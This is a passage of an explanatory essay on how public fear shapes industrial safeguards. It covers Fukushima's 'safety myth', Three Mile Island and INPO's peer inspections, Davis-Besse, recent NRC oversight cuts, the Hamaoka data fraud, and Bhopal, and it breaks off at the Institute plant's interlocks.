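Japanese investigators use the phrase "safety myth" for the belief that a severe accident, one that badly damages the reactor core, could not happen in Japan. An independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, interviewed 1,167 people and described the myth's effects in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). Regulators and power companies had long insisted that "the safety of nuclear power is guaranteed," so both wanted to avoid any finding that might close a reactor or help anti-nuclear activists in court. TEPCO's central risk meetings discussed the loss of public trust and reactor downtime, but never a severe accident.

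A separate government committee reached a similar view. In *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura*, its chairman, Hatamura (2012), said that the promoters of nuclear power had relied on a "myth of safety", created "to smooth over public unease". The International Atomic Energy Agency also concluded in its 2015 report that people in Japan had widely assumed an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

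The myth weakened regulation and emergency planning. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plants, told the companies they did not need to consider a station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant), then asked them to write the justification for this. Hatamura said that the emergency manual did not cover severe accidents and that the off-site emergency centres had no protection against radiation. When the Diet commission surveyed evacuees, fewer than 15 percent reported any evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10 percent said anyone had told them an accident was possible.

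### What TEPCO admitted

TEPCO at first maintained that nobody could have prepared for such a tsunami. DW reported that the company's reform task force abandoned that position in October 2012. TEPCO (2012) acknowledged that it had stopped adding severe accident measures in 2002, partly because it feared that admitting more were necessary might help people who were suing to close reactors. It also feared that new measures might "exacerbate siting community and public anxiety" and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. The company was afraid that it would have to shut its plants until the measures were ready, and that publishing its tsunami studies would lead to an immediate shutdown.

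A fuller analysis by TEPCO in March 2013 shows how these fears affected engineering decisions. The staff who designed the plant's equipment assumed that acknowledging a need for tsunami defences would mean admitting the existing plant was unsafe, and that only a defence that stopped the water completely would satisfy the neighbours and the regulator. They therefore gave little thought to partial measures, such as waterproofing the battery rooms or storing spare power supplies, which would have been cheaper and quicker than a sea wall.

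Fear can make a worthwhile safeguard look like a bad bargain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a measure costs 1 billion yen and lowers the probability of a 10 trillion yen accident by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth 10 billion yen to the company, ten times what it costs. But if announcing it also carries a 5 percent chance of a shutdown that would cost 200 billion yen, that adds an expected 10 billion yen to the cost, and the company loses by acting. A more frightened public raises the cost of an accident, which favours the safeguard, but it also raises the cost of admitting that the safeguard is necessary. A shutdown would come sooner, and managers can easily persuade themselves that the accident will never happen.

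### The 2008 estimate

TEPCO designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached on that coast in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and moved some pumps higher. That year a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch opposite Fukushima, where no large tsunami was on record.

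In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send a tsunami up to 15.7 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the ground around the reactor buildings stood at about 10 metres. Management looked into a sea wall, which would have cost several tens of billions of yen, but doubted the calculation and in June 2009 asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review it. An employee who feared further delay got a working group started in August 2010, seven months before the tsunami struck.

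The calculated height was close to the real one partly by luck, since a magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about sixteen times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake. Even so, the estimate gave TEPCO a reason to protect its power supplies while the experts argued. The Diet commission found that TEPCO and NISA had both known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA did not publish or keep records of its assessments of the tsunami defences, so a worried public had no way to demand the right safeguard.

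### A condenser that failed safe

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that could work without electricity. According to Idaho National Laboratory, steam rises from the reactor into tubes that pass through a tank of cold water, condenses, and flows back down to the reactor. The water in the tank slowly boils away into the open air. The system needs no pump, and operators start it by opening one valve on the return pipe. Unit 1's condenser could run for about eight hours before anyone had to refill the tank.

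The unit had two of these systems, A and B. According to Modern Power Systems, each had four motor-driven valves. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor, and valves 2 and 3 were outside it. Operators used valve 3 to turn each system on and off. The condensers started automatically six minutes after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor so fast that the operators shut off B and repeatedly switched A on and off to stay within the permitted cooling rate.

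When the tsunami cut the power, a safety feature stopped the condenser. The condenser's pipes carry steam from the reactor out of the containment, so a broken pipe could release radioactive material. A circuit monitored the pipes and would close their valves if it detected a break. The designers had made the circuit fail-safe, so losing power would also close the valves. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017) gives a working group's estimate that the valves had closed almost completely. TEPCO said that the inner valves had stopped partway, at an unknown position.

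Closed valves are safe if a pipe has broken, but dangerous if the pipe is intact and there is no other cooling. The designers had guarded against a leak but had hardly considered a long loss of power. Unit 2 had a different cooling system. Its valves stayed as they were when the power failed, and the system ran for about 70 hours. The Science Council of Japan group thought the same design could have delayed the meltdown in unit 1 by about eight hours.

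The operators were badly prepared to work out what had happened. They had never run the condenser before that day, their instruments were dead, and the Diet commission found that TEPCO had given them no manual or training for it. At 18:18 some battery power returned, and indicator lamps showed that the outer valves of system A were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. At 18:25 they closed valve 3 again, partly because they suspected that the inner valves had shut and worried that the tank was running dry. The tank was still 65 percent full seven months later, against a normal level of 80 percent, and TEPCO concluded that the condenser could have kept cooling if the operators had left the valve open.

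It may already have been too late to save the core. In TEPCO's simulation, the water fell below the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and core damage started at about 18:50. Overheated fuel also produces hydrogen, which can collect in the condenser's tubes and stop the flow through them.

The larger mistake was probably that the managers directing the work from the emergency response building believed until about 23:50 that the condenser was still cooling the reactor. If they had known earlier that it wasn't, they could have started preparing sooner to pump in water from fire engines. Pumping began only at 5:46 the next morning. The Science Council of Japan group was not certain that acting sooner would have prevented the meltdown. But it thought that preventing the explosion at unit 1 could also have saved units 2 and 3, where debris and repeated evacuations hampered the work.

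### Venting in Japan and filters in Europe

As a damaged reactor heats up, steam and hydrogen raise the pressure in the containment. Operators can vent some of the gas into the atmosphere, accepting a small release of radioactive material to avoid a much larger one if the containment bursts. TEPCO had installed vents for this purpose between 1994 and 2002, so this safeguard, unlike the tsunami defences, was in place, but operators lacked practice in using it.

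According to the Science Council of Japan group, people in the Japanese nuclear industry believed they should and could prevent any release of radioactive material. A company that has promised this will find it awkward to rehearse a deliberate release. At unit 1, workers tried to open the vent by flashlight while radiation rose, using a manual with incomplete diagrams. They succeeded at about 14:30 on 12 March, nearly twenty hours after core damage probably began. At unit 2, they opened the vent valve in advance, but the explosion at unit 3 shut it, and they could not get the vent to work again. Gas carrying large amounts of radioactive material then leaked through the damaged containment. The group thought venting early through the pool of water beneath the reactor, which traps some of the radioactive material, might have limited the releases.

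Some European countries had dealt with the same problem in the 1980s by fitting filters to their vents. Sweden began after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1985, its Barsebäck plant, across the water from Copenhagen, got the first filter, a large concrete tower full of gravel. The other Swedish reactors had filters by the end of 1988. After Chernobyl, France installed sand filters at its reactors, and German operators adopted filtered vents.

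If a reactor core melts, a filter can trap most of the radioactive particles that would otherwise contaminate the land for decades. To install one, a government has to admit openly that the core might melt. Swedish politicians may have found this easier because the public had already debated the danger. All three options in a 1980 referendum would eventually have closed the country's reactors, so the companies would have struggled to convince people that the reactors were perfectly safe.

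The European filters show that public fear can lead to equipment that addresses the right hazard. They are weaker evidence about how well safeguards work after installation, since no European operator has yet had to use one in a severe accident. TEPCO's vents also looked adequate until its workers needed them.

### Was fear really to blame?

Many critics would explain Fukushima by cost and regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it let the companies decide how to prepare for severe accidents. As nuclear power became less profitable, TEPCO focused more on cutting costs. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) points to criminal investigations and trials that revealed how management had put off its tsunami defences. A company in TEPCO's position also has a motive to blame public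 anxiety, since that sounds better than admitting it wanted to save money.

In its 2013 analysis, TEPCO admitted to fearing both lawsuits and expensive requirements. It also said that management had classed safety measures as a risk because of their "excessive cost burden". Cost is the simpler explanation for the missing sea wall, which would have been just as expensive to build if the public had been calmer.

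Some of the failures had little to do with public opinion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site. They briefed NISA in 2006 and 2008 on the order, but NISA did not pass the information on to the power companies. TEPCO staff visited American plants but did not notice the new measures, and they missed published reports that mentioned them. The measures closely resembled what workers at Fukushima later had to improvise, such as pumping in water from fire engines and powering instruments with spare batteries.

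At least one Japanese company prepared well despite the public's fear. Narabayashi notes in *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* that the tsunami also struck the Fukushima Daini, Onagawa and Tokai Daini plants, and that all three shut down safely. Onagawa, which belonged to another company, stood on much higher ground. But its builders had chosen the site decades earlier, when allowing for a large tsunami did not mean admitting that an operating plant was unsafe.

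Fear of lawsuits and shutdowns helps explain why TEPCO neglected cheap precautions as well as expensive ones. Waterproof doors, drills and a complete venting manual would have cost little compared with a sea wall, although complacency and extra paperwork also discouraged them. That fear was largely a fear of losing money, so it is hard to separate from cost. The best-supported conclusion is that public anxiety made it expensive for TEPCO to admit the danger, and a weak regulator let the company avoid that expense. Sweden's experience suggests that the same anxiety can do more good when the government orders every plant to prepare.

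### Stricter rules and the Hamaoka data

After the accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulators with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which began work in September 2012 outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The NRA's account of its origins quotes the Diet commission's verdict that the old regulators' independence "was a mockery". The NRA's 2013 standards require companies to prepare for severe accidents and long power losses, and they apply to existing reactors as well as new ones. Boiling-water reactors, the type used at Fukushima, must have filtered vents before they restart. Sweden had finished installing its own about a quarter of a century earlier.

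The new regulator has been slow to approve restarts. All of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the accident, and by September 2026 only 15 had resumed operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Eleven were running then. The government now wants to make maximum use of nuclear power, and public acceptance has gradually grown as fuel prices have risen, though opinion remains divided.

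The most serious known challenge to the new rules came from Hamaoka, a Chubu Electric Power plant on a stretch of coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu shut it down in 2011 at the government's request, and applied in 2014 and 2015 for the safety reviews it needed to restart two reactors. The NRA had to decide how strong an earthquake the reactors must withstand. The stronger the shaking a company must assume, the harder it is to show that an old plant can withstand it.

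Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. Outside lawyers found that its employees had instead picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Of 225 suspect assessments, the lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208. They could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived.

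ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit over delays. The strict new review probably added to the pressure on the team, but it may not have started the fraud. An unnamed source in The Mainichi's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) says the manipulation may have begun after a 2009 earthquake shook one of the plant's reactors beyond its design limits. If so, the fraud began before both Fukushima and the new rules.

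The NRA had been reviewing the plant for more than a decade when a whistleblower's tip exposed the manipulation. Chubu's senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The NRA then acted much more firmly than its predecessor had with TEPCO. It suspended the review in December 2025, and it never gave Chubu permission to run the two reactors based on the false data. In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications.

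Chubu has since submitted a reform plan (Nippon.com, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December, Xinhua reported, citing Japanese media, that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). Chubu still intends to apply again to restart both reactors.

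## American reactors after Three Mile Island

The United States rebuilt its reactor safety system after the Three Mile Island accident, three decades before Japan rebuilt its own, and no American power reactor has melted down since. The accident hurt almost nobody, but it frightened enough people to change how nuclear plants trained their staff and how their owners monitored one another. This is one of the strongest cases for the claim that fear produces safeguards.

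### The accident

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so without this water the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. As the designers intended, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction.

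Backup pumps started within seconds, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two supply lines. Workers may have forgotten to reopen the valves after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights, and nobody noticed the other. After eight minutes, an operator found the closed valves and opened them. The delay had little effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

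The relief valve did far more damage. It should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A control panel light showed that the electric power holding it open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. More than a third of the reactor's cooling water, about 32,000 gallons, escaped in the first 100 minutes.

The emergency cooling system could still have saved the core. It started automatically two minutes into the accident and pumped in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. It was rising, at first because pumps were adding water and the water was expanding as it heated up. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill up, so within minutes they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons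 a minute. Steam bubbles then formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the tank, so the operators still believed the reactor had plenty. By 6:48 as much as two thirds of the core was above the water, and part of it melted.

### What the investigators found

More than 100,000 people fled the area, according to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*. The small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

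A commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, concluded in October 1979 that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. But it did not put most of the blame on the four men in the control room. Their training had not prepared them for a small leak, and more than a hundred alarms obscured the important signals.

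No one had told the operators at Three Mile Island about an incident in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too, a relief valve had stuck open and the operators had cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the warning never reached the Three Mile Island operators.

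The Kemeny Commission criticized the NRC just as strongly for concentrating on equipment design and large pipe breaks while paying little attention to operators or small failures. After years without a serious accident, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction, much like the safety myth in Japan before Fukushima. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Three Mile Island* that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant.

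The NRC addressed these weaknesses by tightening its rules on operator training, control-room design, emergency planning and radiation protection, and by creating a separate enforcement office. Public alarm had centred on radiation and on a hydrogen bubble in the reactor, which turned out to be unable to explode. The reforms probably fitted the hazard mainly because they were based on a competent investigation rather than directly on the public's fears.

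### Companies that inspect one another

The Kemeny Commission also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body whose board consists mainly of their own chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how the institute worked around 2010.

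INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and a week or two writing up the results. They also tested the plant's operators by watching them handle simulated emergencies.

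Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Companies often lent staff to a plant that was struggling.

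Besides avoiding embarrassment, the companies had a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. They jointly owned the mutual insurer that covered their plants, so each helped pay for the others' losses. The insurer charged less for sites that INPO rated well. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and would probably have lost its coverage.

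Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how an industry with appalling safety practices came to police itself. After Three Mile Island, another meltdown at a badly run plant could have led voters and politicians to close even the well-run ones, so every company had a stake in how well the others maintained their plants. Cooperation was easier because most of these companies were regional monopolies, which could lend a good engineer to a struggling plant without helping a rival.

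INPO shared its detailed assessments only with the companies' leaders and site managers, although it told the NRC about serious problems. This secrecy let managers admit faults to people who could fix them without giving opponents evidence to use in court. The risk of creating such evidence had discouraged Japanese companies from preparing for accidents. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO's grades are deserved.

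### Peach Bottom

INPO had to earn its authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. Its hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

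INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters, but Philadelphia Electric's answers did not satisfy it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company submitted a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO called seriously flawed. INPO criticised the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill saw this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout". But more than two years passed between INPO's first warning and the shutdown, and only the NRC had the legal power to order it. The commission considered self-policing a supplement to government regulation and cited industries where it had failed without a strong regulator.

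### Fewer shutdowns, and what they leave out

The accident at Three Mile Island began with an unplanned automatic shutdown. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven of these a year, and by the 2000s the average was below one. This is a useful measure because each shutdown means that something went wrong and the safety systems had to respond.

By the same measure, however, that accident counts as one shutdown, the same as any other. The count also leaves out slow damage that has not yet affected the reactor's operation, and backup equipment that would fail if needed. A stopped reactor earns nothing, so a company has a reason to avoid shutdowns even if it cares little about safety. A manager can also keep the number low by running a reactor that should be stopped.

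Counting meltdowns avoids these problems, but there are few to count. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for about 4,500 since. At one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, there would have been about nine more, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 8,000. This suggests a real improvement, but a single accident is a poor guide to the earlier rate. If the true rate was one per 2,000 reactor-years and Three Mile Island was bad luck, the chance of no meltdowns since would have been about one in ten even without reforms. The clean record also doesn't rule out a present rate of one per 1,500 reactor-years, which for 95 reactors would mean a meltdown about every 16 years.

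### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 forerunner incident, came close to a much worse accident 25 years later. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. CBS News reported that Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant down, but its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep it running until the end of March 2002. According to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, the NRC shelved the order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February.

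On 7 March the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through three cracked tubes and eaten through 165 millimetres of carbon steel, according to NEI Magazine. Only a stainless steel lining 6.35 millimetres thick still held back the water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much faster than Three Mile Island did.

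The plant would then have depended on its emergency cooling, which after a large leak has to collect the spilled water in a sump and pump it back into the reactor. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, had reported in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that problems with these sumps had come back four times since the NRC declared the issue resolved. It also counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing at one or more of at least 62 plants. The NRC had resolved some of these improvements on paper as early as 1978.

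The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The NRC (2003) replied that the report was "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and that FirstEnergy's agreement to shut down early had made an order unnecessary. Whatever the motive, six weeks added little to a hole that had taken years to form. The greater failure was that nobody had recognised the signs. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that NRC inspectors knew of indications of leaks and corrosion but did not understand their importance. INPO had not found the hole during its visits either.

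Still, an inspection that the NRC had insisted on found the hole before the lining, about a quarter of an inch of steel, gave way. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the cost gave every other owner a reason to inspect its own reactor lids. The NRC also trained its inspectors to detect corrosion.

### Plants sold into competitive markets

If commercial pressure delayed the inspection at Davis-Besse, stronger competition might make reactors more dangerous. Changes in the American electricity market came close to an experiment on this. State regulators had traditionally set the prices utilities charged and usually let the utilities recover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices.

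*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses difference-in-differences to estimate how the sale of plants affected their safety. This method compares the change at plants that were sold with the change over the same years at plants that were not. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly incidents fell from 10 to 6 at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales is then a drop of two, because the other two would probably have happened anyway. The method assumes that without the sales both groups would have followed the same trend.

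Hausman found that safety improved on several measures after the sales, while the plants generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman was a little more cautious, writing that safety did not worsen and may have improved. The likely reason is that an incident can stop a reactor, and a company paid at the market price loses income for every hour its reactor is idle.

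This incentive favours precautions that keep a plant running and discourages those that require a shutdown, such as an early inspection of the reactor lid. The study's measures also depend on fairly common events, so they provide little information about the chance of a meltdown.

The new owners also did not face competition in which a company could gain by dropping a safeguard. Every reactor was still subject to the NRC, INPO and the mutual insurer, and most rivals ran coal or gas plants rather than reactors. Hausman's result is good evidence that companies can compete on price without becoming less safe when an outside body holds them all to the same rules. It does not show what they would have done without those rules.

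### The cost of fear

The same fear that improved existing reactors also helped to prevent new ones. Rothwell (1992) notes in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* that licensing slowed after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and again after Three Mile Island. Delay was expensive because builders had borrowed heavily. If a company had borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent interest, each year of delay would add $200 million to its costs, and new rules could force it to rip out work it had just completed. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the decade after the accident.

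Public fear was only one cause of the reactor cancellations. Utilities had begun cancelling plants in the mid-1970s because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Some of the cancelled plants would have had no customers for their electricity.

Coal supplied much of the electricity that other cancelled reactors would have produced, and coal smoke kills people every year even without accidents. A large reactor generates seven or eight terawatt-hours a year. Producing that much power from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly what researchers have estimated for air pollution from European coal plants. Even if only ten of the cancelled reactors would have replaced coal, the coal burned instead would have killed tens of thousands of people over thirty years. No estimate of deaths from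 Three Mile Island comes near that. Voters feared a meltdown far more than smoke, and the law reflected that fear, as Sunstein's work on probability neglect would suggest.

Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, also blames INPO, because nothing obliges it to balance safety against cost. He complains that INPO's chief executive never mentioned economics or the harm done by other sources of electricity in 36 pages of testimony to Congress in 2019. The complaint is fairer about new plants than old ones, because the greatest loss came from reactors that were never built. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s, so better-run plants also displaced coal.

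### Cutting inspections after a good record

The NRC is now loosening the system, partly because it has worked so well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing and remove unnecessary burdens from its oversight. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had wanted such reforms for more than a decade, according to its *Accelerating NRC Reform*. AI data centres' demand for electricity has made new reactors attractive again, and one company is preparing to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

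On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, with related ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Two resident inspectors will stay at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that many inspections took a lot of time and found very little, and that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000. Before the vote, Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* described an internal proposal to cut hours by 56 percent for emergency preparedness, 48 percent for security and 30 percent for reactor safety.

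Finding few problems is a good reason to inspect less only if plants would stay careful without the inspections, and it is hard to tell from the NRC's data whether they would. Inspectors will also record fewer problems of very low significance, which will make a slow decline harder to spot. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not think the reduction was "evil" in itself but wanted the agency to check its effects.

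The inspection most relevant to Davis-Besse examines whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. According to NRC slides, the commissioners kept this inspection but cut the team from four people to two, limited its scope and scheduled it every three years. Plants will also run their own security drills by 2028 while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

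In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" but leave the dose limits unchanged. Supporters quoted in ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) call the old principle a moving target, since a regulator can always ask for a little less exposure. In November the agency limited the work of its independent safety advisers to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

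Some critics worry more about the regulator's independence than about any one inspection. The White House budget office can now review the NRC's safety rules, and many of the agency's staff have taken early retirement. Allison Macfarlane, who once chaired the NRC, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. INPO and the insurer remain, so the industry still has strong reasons to police itself. But at Peach Bottom, INPO needed an NRC willing to close a plant, and nobody has tested how much INPO's grades would matter without such a regulator. The NRC commissioners have suspended a planned review of how well engineering inspections work and told staff to conduct a revised review 24 months after the new inspections begin.

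## Bypassed interlocks in chemical plants, from Bhopal to West Virginia

The deadliest industrial accident in history happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid used there to make insecticides. MIC reacts violently with water, and its vapour severely damages the lungs. About 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the city while people slept.

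Union Carbide also made and stored MIC at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. Few people in Bhopal feared the chemical before the leak, but people in Institute have feared it since. The two plants therefore allow a rough comparison of safeguards with and without public fear.

### Five safeguards at Bhopal

The Bhopal plant had several defences against a leak. By December 1984 none of them could stop a large one.

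| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that any reaction would start slowly | Off since June; managers had drained the coolant for use elsewhere |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and far too small for a leak of this size |
| Flare | Burn off escaping gas | Disconnected; workers had removed a corroded pipe and not replaced it |
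| Water curtain | Spray water on escaping gas | Working, but the jets reached about 15 metres and the gas came out at about 30 |
| Alarms | Warn the staff and the neighbours | Temperature alarm useless; public siren soon switched off |

Turning off the refrigeration also made the temperature alarm useless, because the tank was now always warmer than the alarm's setting. Workers noticed the leak when their eyes began to sting. The plant's practice was not to alarm the neighbours over small leaks, so someone turned off the public siren after a few minutes. It came on again only after the gas had spread through the city.

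Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee let the water in deliberately, while others blame careless pipe-washing. Either way, the safeguards should have limited the consequences. In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Lessons from Bhopal 40 Years Later* (2024), the safety specialist Trish Kerin describes a plant that was designed and run differently from its American model, sometimes because inferior equipment was cheaper. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance.

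Nobody knows how many people died. The first official count was about 2,260. Kerin gives estimates of up to 5,000 deaths that night, the Associated Press's *Bayer Drops Plan for Toxic MIC Production* puts the total at about 15,000, and some campaigners count more than 20,000. The figures differ partly because survivors kept dying of their injuries for years.

A leak of phosgene, another poison gas, killed a worker in 1981, and the following year a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began writing that the plant endangered the city. But these warnings did not cause widespread fear. Many people in the settlements around the plant did not know what it made, and the state government defended its safety. Bhopal therefore shows how a company may let safeguards decay when hardly anyone outside is worried, which makes it poor evidence that fear fails to produce safeguards.

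### What Americans did after Bhopal

Union Carbide responded immediately at Institute, shutting the MIC unit for several months and installing $5 million worth of safety equipment, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Then, in August 1985, a leak of other chemicals from the plant sent 136 people to hospital.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, which required companies to report their hazardous chemicals and local committees to plan for accidents. In 1990 Congress also called for rules to prevent accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The standard requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train their staff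 and review the analysis every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later added a similar programme to protect people living nearby. Bhopal and a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas, which killed 23 workers, both contributed to these prevention rules.

The 1990 law also created the Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone. It did not start work until 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*.

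A simpler remedy was to stop storing MIC. The chemical was only an intermediate, made in one step of the process and used up in the next. Trevor Kletz, a leading writer on chemical safety, argued in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that storing it had been convenient but not essential. If the Bhopal plant had used its MIC as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Kletz's slogan was "What you don't have can't leak", and many companies cut their stocks of such chemicals within a year. Unlike valves and alarms, this kind of safeguard can't be switched off.

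The Institute plant kept its MIC storage tanks. The Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes more than thirty years of research into alternatives by the plant's successive owners. Union Carbide reviewed 97 patents and judged that none worked as well as its own process. The next owner, Rhone-Poulenc, studied a method that DuPont was using in Texas to make and consume MIC in one continuous step, but did not adopt it, possibly because of patents. By 2008 Institute was the only American plant that stored large amounts of MIC.

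### The interlock and the weak heater

Bayer CropScience bought the plant in 2002. One of the plant's units used MIC to make the insecticide methomyl, and the process left a waste solvent that still contained some methomyl. Before Bayer could burn this waste as boiler fuel, it had to destroy the methomyl in a 4,500-gallon steel vessel called the residue treater.

Methomyl releases heat when it gets hot and breaks down. If it trickles into a vessel of clean solvent at 135 °C, it breaks down almost as fast as it arrives, and the solvent absorbs the heat. In a cool vessel, it accumulates. Once a large amount starts to react, the heat speeds up the reaction, which releases still more heat. Two interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut, one until the solvent was hot enough and the other until it was circulating.

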